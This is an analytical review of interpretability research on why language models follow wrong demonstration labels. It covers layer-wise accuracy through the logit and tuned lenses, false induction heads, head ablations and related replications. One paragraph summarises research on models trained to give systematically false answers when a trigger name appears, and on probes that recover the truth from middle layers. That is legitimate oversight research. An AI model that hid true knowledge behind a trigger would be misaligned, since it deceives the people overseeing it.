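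The critical layer is the first layer at which the accuracy gap reaches half its final value. Any gap that grows from zero has such a layer, even if it grows steadily, so finding one is not in itself a discovery. The more informative result is that GPT-J's critical layer is in nearly the same place for film reviews, hate speech and news topics, which suggests that one mechanism introduces the wrong labels in all these tasks.

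The next table shows how often an early exit beat the full model when the labels were permuted. The 16 datasets are the original 14, the toy task, and a version of the film reviews with "A" and "B" as labels.

| Model | Exit after layer | Datasets where early exit was better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 15 of 16 |
| GPT2-XL | 36 of 48 | 13 of 16 |
| GPT-NeoX | 27 of 44 | 14 of 16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 19 of 32 | 16 of 16 |
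| Pythia 410M | 14 of 24 | 11 of 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 13 of 32 | 12 of 16 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5 of 32 | 11 of 16 |
| Pythia 12B | 16 of 36 | 11 of 16 |

For the instruction-tuned models, the counts were 11, 12 and 13. Halawi and colleagues conclude that neither model size nor instruction tuning seems to affect overthinking. They also use Llama 2, which was trained on far more text for its size than the older models, to rule out undertraining as the cause.

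The counts for GPT-J and Llama 2 are convincing, but those for the Pythia models are not. If early exit made no difference, 11 or more wins out of 16 would happen about one time in ten. The chance is higher if the researchers compared several layers before choosing one. They may have, since the exit layers range from 5 to 36, and their averages for GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX use different cut-offs, 30 and 32.

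Another problem with the Pythia 6.9B result is that the exit comes four layers before the critical layer, where the demonstrations have had little effect on accuracy. A layer that does no better than chance can still score higher than a final layer that copies the wrong labels and falls below chance, so higher accuracy from early exit doesn't necessarily mean that the middle layer gave good answers.

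### What removing the late layers recovers

The table below shows how large the benefit is in calibrated accuracy (percent), averaged over the 14 datasets. The cut comes after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The last two columns show accuracy after removing only one of the two types of component from the late layers.

| Model | Labels | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
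|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | Permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

With permuted labels, removing GPT-J's last 12 layers improves its score by 10.3 points. GPT2-XL gains 2.7 points and GPT-NeoX gains 0.9. Halawi and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.5 points for each figure, which would make GPT-J's gain clear and the other two indistinguishable from noise.

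However, those standard errors may be too large for averages. An error of 1.5 is about what a single dataset with 1,000 questions would produce, and the mean of 14 such datasets should have an error of about 0.4. If the smaller figure is right, the gain for GPT2-XL is probably real, but the gain for GPT-NeoX remains doubtful. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from the choice of datasets, which could matter more.

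GPT-J's late layers add only 1.5 points of accuracy when the demonstration labels are correct, but they lower accuracy a lot when the labels are wrong. Perhaps by layer 16 the model's prior and the correct demonstrations already favor the same answer to most questions, so more evidence from the demonstrations changes few answers.

Much of the harm has already happened by layer 16, where GPT-J scores 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with permuted ones. This 16.3-point gap, which arises before the layers that the experiment removes, is 58% of the final 28.1-point gap. Exiting earlier would avoid more of the wrong labels' influence, but earlier layers are also less accurate with correct labels.

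### Why late attention matters in GPT-J

Only attention moves information between positions, so the wrong labels must influence the final answer through attention heads. Halawi and colleagues suggest that a model computes whether a demonstration's label fits its text only around the critical layer. If so, heads in late layers could use this information, but heads in early layers could not, because it would not yet exist at the positions they attend to.

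To test this idea, the researchers set the output of all late attention heads to zero but kept the late MLPs, and then did the reverse. With permuted labels, removing the attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy by 10.2 points, almost as much as removing the entire layers, while removing the MLPs raised it by only 0.6. With correct labels, removing the late attention heads lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The late attention heads therefore account for nearly all the accuracy GPT-J loses after layer 16 when labels are permuted. Part of that loss comes from a few heads that copy wrong labels, which the researchers call false induction heads.

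The other two models provide weaker support for this conclusion. GPT2-XL gained 1.5 points more without its late attention than without its late layers, but that difference is within the stated error. GPT-NeoX lost 0.8 points without late attention. Setting a component to zero is also a crude intervention. If a head's output is usually far from zero, removing it gives the following layers a vector unlike any in training, which can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the labels. Halawi and colleagues mention this problem and suggest replacing each head's output with its average.

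### Whether the model "knows" the answer

A score of 47.7% is far from knowing the answers. Random guessing would average about 37% over these datasets, six of which have two classes and the rest three or more. At layer 16, with permuted labels, GPT-J beats guessing by about 11 points. With correct demonstrations, the full model beats it by about 29. Even if the middle layer's advantage over guessing reflects real knowledge, it is less than half of what the model can show in a good prompt. (The full model's average of 37.4% with permuted labels is about the guessing rate, but GPT-J wasn't simply guessing, because its errors favoured the false label.)

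The averages also give little information about individual questions. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-J would answer 477 correctly at layer 16 and 374 at the final layer, so at least 103 must change from right to wrong. The number could be much higher if other questions change from wrong to right. Some of the answers that become wrong would have been correct at layer 16 by chance. With calibrated accuracy, an answer can also change from right to wrong only because the label probabilities for other questions changed. The averages therefore don't show that GPT-J had identified the correct answer to any particular question before getting it wrong.

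Tracking individual questions through the layers would give more direct evidence. If most of the questions that GPT-J gets right at layer 16 with wrong demonstrations were also ones it gets right with correct demonstrations, luck would be a poor explanation for those answers.

Another way to look for knowledge is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's vector as input and predicts the true answer. Halawi and colleagues argue that the logit lens is a stricter test. The vectors have thousands of entries, so a probe can often learn to separate the classes of an easy task even if the model doesn't use the difference. The logit lens has no parameters to train, and it reads the vector along the directions the model uses to produce words. If a layer does well under the logit lens, a probe would do well too, but the reverse doesn't hold.

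Their argument favours the logit lens as evidence of a leaning toward the right word. Probes can still provide strong evidence of knowledge when the experiment has a good comparison. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Each model could answer truthfully without the name, so the researchers knew what it was able to do. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even in prompts with "Bob". The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. (AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a false one.)

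Those models learned their errors through changes to their weights, so the figures don't apply to wrong demonstrations. They do show that a model's middle layers can hold usable information about the truth while its output is false. For GPT-J, the logit lens shows a modest leaning toward the truth. A probe might find more information, but it would be weaker evidence of whether the model was about to use it.

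### When nothing in the prompt is wrong

Late layers sometimes lower accuracy even when every demonstration is labeled correctly. In this setting, Halawi and colleagues report that exiting at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets across all models. They suggest that the pretraining goal of predicting the next token in ordinary text may not match the classification task.

This makes the smallest gains with wrong labels hard to interpret. GPT-NeoX improves by 0.9 points without its late layers when the labels are permuted, and by 0.5 when they are correct. About half of the 0.9-point gain could be a general benefit of stopping early. GPT-J doesn't have this problem, since it does 1.5 points worse without its late layers when the labels are correct.

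The middle-layer advantage also depends on the prompt format and on calibration. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats for the film reviews. With wrong labels, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten of them. Four formats showed no such rise, and the remaining one had poor accuracy even with correct labels. Without calibration, GPT-J's early-layer accuracy was much noisier and sometimes stayed at chance, although early exit still beat the full model on most datasets.

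### Are permuted labels just new names?

Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model treats permuted labels as new names for the classes, in which case following them would not be a mistake. They replaced the film-review labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", then swapped the two letters in the incorrect demonstrations. If the model treated all label names as arbitrary, its layers should behave the same way with words and letters, but they behaved differently. Despite the incorrect demonstrations, a middle layer did better than guessing with the original words, while no early exit did with the letters, though accuracy with the letters still fell further toward the final layer.

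The control with letters as labels is good evidence that the middle layers use the ordinary meanings of "Positive" and "Negative". Neither letter has a natural link to favourable reviews, so a layer that has not yet learned the pairing from the prompt can do no better than chance.

Better answers at middle layers don't establish that the final answer is an error, however. A model that follows a reversed rule has to work out that a review is favourable before it can answer "Negative". If working this out first raises the score for "Positive", the middle layers will look more accurate even when the model is reversing the labels correctly. A better answer at layer 16 could therefore come from a model misled by bad examples or from one that has understood a new naming scheme.

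A model can also fit the definition of overthinking simply because its middle layers have learned nothing from the prompt. When the demonstrations swap the letters "A" and "B", a middle layer that guesses between them scores 50%, while a final layer that has learned the swap scores less. Claims about better answers at middle layers therefore need a comparison with chance as well as with the final layer.

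### The tuned lens

The logit lens works only if a middle layer stores its prediction in roughly the same form as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that this condition often isn't met. In GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read.

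Even where it gives sensible results, the logit lens can be biased toward certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the lens and the final layer gave each token over ordinary text, then compared the two averages using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In GPT-Neo the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The divergence between the final outputs of a small Pythia model and a much larger one was only 0.0068 bits. Calibrated accuracy removes a constant bias toward one label, so this bias alone doesn't invalidate the GPT-J results, but calibration can't help when the lens can't decode the layer at all.

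Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation for each layer:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ convert the middle-layer vector into the form that the final decoding step uses. If A_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged and b_ℓ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ on ordinary text so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed.

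A probe learns from true answers, so it may learn a task that the model itself can't do. The tuned lens learns only to predict the model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. If the lens gives better answers than the final layer under wrong demonstrations, the improvement can't come from training on true labels.

Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens and the model depend on the same features. In one layer of Pythia 410M, they removed directions from the vector one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the lens's output and the model's output. The removals that changed the lens's output most also tended to change the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

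They then used the tuned lens to repeat the wrong-label experiment on BLOOM (560 million parameters) and two GPT-Neo models (1.3 and 2.7 billion). In the task, SICK, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, choosing among three classes. With incorrect demonstrations, accuracy peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer, only 7 to 12 points above the 33% expected from guessing, and fell to the level of guessing by the end. The peak margin is close to GPT-J's at layer 16, and it was found in models where the logit lens doesn't work. The replication isn't fully independent, because Halawi and Steinhardt also worked on the tuned lens.

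### Tests on newer models

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) report the most direct recent replication in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. They used permuted labels on eight classification tasks, seven from the original 14 plus the toy task. With incorrect demonstrations, accuracy on all eight tasks peaked at an intermediate layer and then dropped.

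Their layer-by-layer curves come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained further with LayerSkip, a method that encourages better predictions in the middle layers. The curves therefore show that overthinking can occur in a newer model, but not how well the middle layers of an ordinary Llama 3 predict. In all four models they tested, the first half of the network was of little use because its layers often assigned high probability to wrong answers.

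The design also helps with the objection about new names. Wynn and colleagues suspected that their models had memorised the datasets, since the models often did as well without demonstrations as with correct ones. They replaced the labels with words such as "river" and "stone", and specified in each prompt's instruction which class each word stood for. Permuted demonstrations contradicted that instruction, so a model that followed them was making a mistake by the prompt's definitions. This was less clear in the experiment with "A" and "B".

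Liu reports a much sharper drop in accuracy in Llama 3.2 1B. The task was to label descriptions as "dog" or "cat", and every demonstration had the label "cat". On descriptions of dogs, the logit lens gave about 100% accuracy at layers 9 to 11 and 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it.

However, the test items all had the answer "dog", so the middle layers would also score 100% if they simply ranked "dog" above "cat" for every input. The control prompts give some reason to suspect this. Their labels were balanced and nothing in them was misleading, yet accuracy was also about 100% at layers 9 to 11 and ended at 49%. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions cancels any bias, since both use the same lens and the same target word. The comparison does show that the repeated label affects the later layers, but it can't show that the middle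 layers distinguish dogs from cats. That would require the same measurement on descriptions of cats.

Liu also argues that the reversal is evidence against the Bayesian account, because no Bayesian learner would compute the correct answer and then discard it. But the account describes how a model's final predictions depend on its prompt and doesn't specify the order of the model's internal steps. A network could first identify the animal and then combine that result with its evidence about which labels the prompt uses. Its middle layers would then favour "dog" even if its final answer were exactly the Bayesian one.

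Logit lens readings may be less reliable in recent models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer's output with the final output during ordinary question answering, without wrong demonstrations. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity rose early and smoothly. In Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models, it stayed fairly low through most of the network and rose sharply near the end.

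In another test, the model could stop as soon as a layer's output was close enough to the final output, which was known in advance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers while losing no more than 5 points of accuracy, and Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.2%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was an exception to the trend and could skip 7.3%.

These results don't rule out overthinking in newer models, because a middle layer with a better answer has to differ from the final layer. But they do mean that if the logit lens shows only chance accuracy halfway through Llama 3 or Qwen, the layer may hold no better answer, or it may encode one in a form that the final decoding step can't read. A tuned lens trained for that model could help distinguish the two.

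## Attention heads that carry wrong labels to the answer

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the harm from wrong labels in GPT-J to five attention heads, about 1% of the total. Experiments on newer models have also found heads that pass on wrong information from the examples, but many more heads seem to be involved, and removing a few of them helps less.

### How induction heads copy

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, a kind of attention head that continues repeated patterns. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", which followed the first "cat", and makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

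The induction head has to attend to the position after the matching word, so it depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position. The position of "sat" then contains the information that "cat" came before it, and the induction head can match this against the current word.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that following token's score (copying). Using random tokens prevents the model from relying on phrases memorized in training.

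Some heads that pass this test also match words by meaning. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model did this on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On a range of similar problems, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to another category. A head like this could pass on a wrong label as easily as a correct one, because it selects a label by the text before it.

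Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence is causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. For example, induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which models get much better at using earlier text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it, not that the head caused the ability to develop.

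### The three properties of a false induction head

Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do the same with wrong labels. In their toy task, a prompt might label every plant "sport". When the final word is "beet", a false induction head attends to the "sport" labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and makes "sport" more likely as the answer. Such a head has three properties:

- It is label-attending, meaning that it concentrates its attention on the labels in the demonstrations.
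- It is class-sensitive, meaning that it prefers labels whose inputs belong to the same class as the question.
- It is label-promoting, meaning that it raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

The prefix-matching score measures the first two properties together. With C classes, it is:

score = attention to same-class labels − (attention to all other labels) / (C − 1)

Suppose there are three classes, and a head gives 0.5 of its attention to same-class labels, 0.2 to the other labels, and the rest to other parts of the prompt. Its score is 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4. If the classes are balanced and the head instead spreads 0.9 of its attention evenly over all the labels, its score is 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0. A head that gives no attention to the labels also scores 0.

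The formula doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, so "false" describes what the head copies in a particular prompt. The same head may copy correct labels when the demonstrations are correct.

In GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers, where the accuracy gap opens. This is consistent with these heads causing the gap, but testing this requires removing them.

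### Removing five heads from GPT-J

Halawi and colleagues selected the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores on the toy task and set their output to zero. They then tested the model on the 14 other datasets, which they had not used to select the heads. The accuracy gap between correct and permuted demonstrations shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with wrong labels and sometimes widened the gap.

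The 38.9% reduction is large for so few heads. Removing all attention after layer 16, as described above, reduced GPT-J's average gap by 40%, from 28.1 to 16.9 points. The comparison is rough, because the 38.9% averages the percentages for each dataset, while the 40% comes from average accuracies. It still suggests that a few heads cause most of the harm from late attention in GPT-J.

The table gives the reduction in the gap for eight of the datasets. A negative value means that the gap widened.

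| Dataset | All labels permuted | Half the labels permuted |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 54.6% | 88.7% |
| Poem sentiment | 30.8% | 66.4% |
| Financial news | 32.7% | 14.7% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 28.6% | −5.2% |
| Inference between sentences (SICK) | 15.3% | −19.7% |
| Inference between sentences (RTE) | 95.2% | 36.4% |
| News topics | 32.3% | 46.6% |
| DBpedia (topics) | 31.8% | 22.4% |
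| Average of all 14 | 39.0% | 15.1% |

The highest value in the first column means little because GPT-J's gap on RTE is small, so a slight change becomes a large percentage. Without RTE, the average reduction for permuted labels is about 35%.

RTE distorts the average for the random-head control much more. With half the labels permuted, removing random heads widened the gap by an average of 16.5% across all 14 datasets, but by 218% on RTE alone. On the other 13 datasets, removing random heads widened the gap by about 1% on average, while removing the five chosen heads reduced it by about 14%. Removing the chosen heads still works better than removing random ones, but the difference is smaller than the published averages suggest.

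The gap can also shrink because accuracy with correct labels falls. On Ethos, removing the heads lowered that accuracy by 6 points, which accounts for part of the reduction in the gap. The film reviews are better evidence, since accuracy with correct labels rose there as well.

### Do the heads push toward the wrong label?

Halawi and colleagues selected the heads by their attention patterns, so they still had to check whether the heads promote the wrong labels. They applied the model's final decoding step to each head's output alone and compared how much that output raised the scores of the permuted and correct labels. On the toy task, the five heads raised the permuted label's score by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

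The result is strong evidence about the direction of the heads' effect, but not about its size. The decoding step first rescales its input to a standard size, so a head with a very small output can score as high as one with a large output. The 6.5 figure therefore doesn't measure how much these heads add to the wrong label's score in the full model.

The ablation measures the effect in the full model, but zeroing heads has the drawback described earlier, and ablating random heads only partly controls for it. Removing a typical head doesn't produce the benefit, but heads that attend strongly to labels may have larger outputs or sit in different layers. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control.

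Most of the accuracy gap remained after the ablation. Removing more heads, up to 75, improved results further on the toy task, but the researchers had used that task to choose the heads.

### Replacing a head's output instead of removing it

Liu used another method, activation patching, to study prompts whose demonstrations are all labeled "cat". The method replaces a head's output in the run with the repeated label with its output from a prompt with balanced, correct labels. In Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads, patching the best single head restored 16.7% of the lost probability of "dog". Patching four heads restored 87.6%, and patching eight restored 129.8%, making "dog" more probable than in the balanced prompt.

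However, when Liu set the heads with the largest direct effect on the choice between "cat" and "dog" to zero, the probability of the correct answer, "dog", stayed close to zero. Removing these heads also lowered accuracy when the demonstrations were correct, so they probably promote labels in general. Liu concludes that the heads are sufficient to restore the answer but not necessary for the error. But the removal and patching tests mostly used different heads. Only one of the two heads that Liu names as having the largest direct effect is among the four in the patching result.

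Liu also argues that false induction heads can't explain a related result. When the demonstrations used labels drawn from five nonsense words, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog", even though there was no single label to copy. The result does not rule out copying, because a head that spreads its attention over many labels could raise the probability of all of them.

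### One wrong example among correct ones

The experiments so far used tasks that a model can partly do without demonstrations. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) chose two tasks that models can't solve without demonstrations and made one demonstration wrong.

In the operator task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. Given "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8" and "9 ? 4 = 13", the model should conclude that the sign means addition and answer 9 to "6 ? 3". To corrupt one example, the researchers apply another operation, as in "7 ? 2 = 5". The other task uses invented words. After "zandolex vundelka means purple sheep" and similar lines, the model must say which colour "zandolex" means, and the corrupted example gives a different colour.

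The table shows accuracy in percent when no example is corrupted.

| Model | Operators, no examples | Operators, 4 examples | Invented words, no examples | Invented words, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35 | 84 | 3 | 95 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37 | 99 | 3 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 | 83 | 7 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 90 | 8 | 93 |

Guessing among three operations would give about 33% accuracy, so the models depend on the examples. One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across all cases and by up to 58 points in the operator task. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples were correct. The models were prompted to think step by step, and the Qwen models ran in their extended reasoning mode, so written reasoning did not prevent the errors.

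Jiao and colleagues then looked at questions that a model answered correctly until the researchers corrupted an example. In the operator task, the corrupted rule accounted for 81% of these new errors in Qwen3 4B and 71% in Llama 3.2 3B. If the models had picked one of the two wrong operations at random, the corrupted rule would account for at most half. In many cases, therefore, the models were following the single wrong example.

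An ideal learner would almost never do this. Suppose it assumes that each example follows the true rule with probability 0.9 and each of the other two rules with probability 0.05. Three examples of addition and one of subtraction then favour addition over subtraction by (0.9/0.05)², or 324 to 1. With seven against one, the odds are about 34 million to 1. The losses are hard to explain as a reasonable response to mixed evidence, unless the learner gives some examples much more weight than others.

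The same corruption caused different losses depending on its position in the prompt, although every example provides equally good evidence. Earlier work found that order matters in prompts with flipped labels, and this result extends that finding to tasks where the model has no prior answer.

### Both rules appear inside the model

Jiao and colleagues trained a probe for each operation at every layer to find out where a model represents the two rules. When one example was corrupted, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted operation, most prominently in the early and middle layers. The researchers conclude that the models encode competing rules at the same time.

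The probes' training weakens this conclusion. Each probe learned to detect whether an operation appeared in at least one of the four demonstrations. A probe that detects subtraction in a prompt with one subtraction example is therefore correct. The layer evidently contains the information that such an example exists, but the model may not be treating subtraction as a possible rule for the next question.

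The logit lens provides more direct evidence about the answer. For this test, the prompt asked which operation the question mark represents. In the results Jiao and colleagues show in detail, both rules had almost zero probability until the late layers. The table gives the values at the last layer they show.

| Demonstrations | Correct rule | Corrupted rule |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.532 | 0.000 |
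| One corrupted | 0.393 | 0.221 |

The model gives the corrupted rule more than half the probability it gives the correct one, although only one example in four supports the corrupted rule. Its confidence in both rules rises in the late layers. The researchers therefore propose two phases, in which early and middle layers create the conflict by encoding the wrong example and late layers fail to resolve it.

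However, the correct rule also emerges in late layers when every example is correct, so late confidence isn't specific to conflicting examples. The logit lens may also miss earlier answers in Llama 3 and Qwen models. The timing is therefore only weak evidence for a separate phase of conflict resolution.

### Vulnerability heads and susceptible heads

Jiao and colleagues looked for attention heads responsible for each phase. A vulnerability head attends strongly to a particular demonstration and changes its output a lot when that demonstration is wrong. Its score is the product of two quantities:

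vulnerability = average attention to the demonstration × relative change in the head's output

A head's score is the average attention it gives each token of a demonstration, multiplied by its sensitivity, which is how much its output changes when the demonstration is corrupted. A head with an average attention of 0.03 and a 40% change in output scores 0.012. Attention and sensitivity were only weakly correlated across heads, so the heads with the highest scores were unusual in both. They were mostly in the early and middle layers.

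A susceptible head favours the correct rule less when one example is wrong. Its score is how much less it directly favours the correct rule over the corrupted one. For example, a head that favours the correct rule by 0.8 with clean examples and by 0.1 with a corrupted one has a score of 0.7. Most of the high-scoring heads were in late layers.

The researchers then masked the highest-scoring heads while the models did the operator task with a corrupted example. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, in percent, after masking 5, 8 and 10 heads.

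| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.6, 4.9, 8.5 | 10.3, 8.4, 8.2 | −0.9, −2.3, −4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.9, 0.9, 1.6 | 1.6, 1.9, 1.9 | −0.4, −2.1, −4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0, 11.1, 8.2 | 0.9, 4.3, 1.3 | −0.7, −2.2, −4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9, 4.6, 2.0 | 1.3, 2.0, 1.4 | −0.9, −2.6, −4.9 |

The abstract reports an improvement of over 10%, but only two of the 24 results for the chosen heads are that high, and the average is 3.9%. These gains are relative, so a model with 70% accuracy would gain 7 points from a 10% improvement and less than 3 from the average one. Since random masking consistently lowered accuracy, the chosen heads seem to contribute to the errors, but in most cases they account for only a small part of them.

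Susceptible heads were more consistent across tasks than vulnerability heads. In Qwen3 4B, the operator and invented-word tasks shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads, but only 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Even an overlap of 4 is far more than expected by chance, because the model has more than 1,000 heads and two random sets of 20 would usually have none in common. Masking the ten most susceptible heads from the invented-word task improved accuracy on the operator task by 3.8% on average.

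Masking vulnerability heads lowered the scores of the top susceptible heads more than masking random heads did, which suggests that the late heads depend partly on the output of the earlier ones. Masking vulnerability heads also reduced the variance in losses between positions by 12% to 23%. Masking either group made Qwen3 4B slightly less uncertain while it wrote out its reasoning, but these changes were small compared with the spread in the measurements.

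### An overridden answer or an unresolved conflict

Halawi et al. describe a model that initially favors the right answer until late attention heads override it with a wrong label. Jiao et al. instead describe a model that represents two rules at once and resolves the conflict between them badly.

The difference comes largely from the tasks. GPT-J has a prior about film reviews, so its middle layers can favour the true label even if every demonstration contradicts it. A model has no prior about what a question mark or "zandolex" means, so the correct and corrupted rules both come from the prompt, and the late layers have no independent answer to override. Consistent with this, the logit lens results for the operator task show the correct rule's probability rising in the late layers instead of peaking in the middle and falling.

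In both accounts, late attention heads favour the wrong answer in response to wrong examples, but they may not be the same kind of head. A false induction head finds demonstrations of the same class as the question. In the operator task, every example is supposed to illustrate the same rule, so matching by class cannot separate the right examples from the wrong one. Researchers could compare the accounts directly by calculating both the prefix-matching score and the susceptibility score for every head in one model.

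Prompts with half their labels permuted fall between the two cases, since both the prior and half the demonstrations support the true label. Removing the five heads from GPT-J helped less with these prompts than with fully permuted ones, probably because a head that matches by class attends to both correct and wrong labels. Their effects partly cancel out, which leaves less harm to remove.

### How much induction heads explain

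*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) challenges the idea that induction heads drive few-shot performance. It compares them with function-vector heads in 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers extract it from the outputs of certain heads and can add it to the model's internal state to make the model do the task without useful examples.

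Wrong labels are part of the method for finding these heads. The experimenter shuffles the labels in a prompt, replaces one head's output with its average from correct prompts for the same task, and measures:

function-vector score = probability of the correct answer after the replacement − probability before it

A high score means the head's usual output can partly offset the effect of wrongly paired examples in a prompt. In every model except Pythia 2.8B, adding the combined function vector to prompts with shuffled labels recovered most of the accuracy that correct demonstrations give.

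Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing induction heads could therefore appear harmful only because some of them also act as function-vector heads.

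To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They tested 19 tasks with ten correct demonstrations each, replacing the removed heads' outputs with averages. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. Setting the outputs to zero gave similar results, so the choice of method is less likely to explain the difference.

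Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. When they blocked the attention pattern typical of induction in 1% to 3% of induction heads, few-shot performance fell in most settings. Yin and Steinhardt argue that the conclusions differ because such experiments did not account for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. They also found that induction heads matter more for another common measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues had used this measure, so their results concern a different ability from the one few-shot accuracy measures.

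The two kinds of head may be related through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

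None of this refutes the ablation in GPT-J, because Halawi and colleagues chose heads by how they attend to labels in few-shot prompts, not by how they copy random sequences. Todd, Li and colleagues report in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that the heads with the greatest effect in GPT-J also attend most to the answers in the demonstrations, and that several of them don't show the induction pattern on random tokens. The five false induction heads could therefore be function-vector heads, induction heads in the strict sense, or neither. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy with correct demonstrations, so their results don't establish which heads copy labels from consistently wrong demonstrations.

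Copying can't fully explain in-context learning. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that an induction head can only promote tokens already in the prompt, so it can't produce a correct label that no demonstration contains. This objection is weaker when a model imitates wrong labels, because the wrong answer is usually a label from the prompt.

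### Ninety heads instead of five

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give a more detailed account of how labels reach the answer in three newer base models: Qwen3 4B, SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models classified sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the position of the label that follows it. About 90 heads in the upper layers then compare the question's class with these stored classes and copy the labels where the classes match. Gao and Gao call these upper-layer heads "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class", which is close to the definition of a false induction head.

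In one test, a demonstration's sentence was replaced with a sentence of the other class while its label stayed the same, which in effect made the label wrong. With six demonstrations, this lowered the difference in log probability between the correct label and the other label by 2.87, which divides the correct label's odds by about 18. Most of the effect passed through the classes stored at the label positions. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed this difference by only 0.08. The effect varied widely between models, and in Llama 3.2 3B, replacing a sentence with one of the other class lowered it by only 0.23.

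No single reader head directly contributed more than 0.2 to the log odds, so it took several of them to produce an ordinary answer. Removing six of the heads that write the class information had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. If newer models handle wrong labels in the same way, removing five heads would probably help them less than it helped GPT-J. Jiao and colleagues found gains of only 1% to 2% for Qwen3 4B, which fits this expectation, although the task was different.

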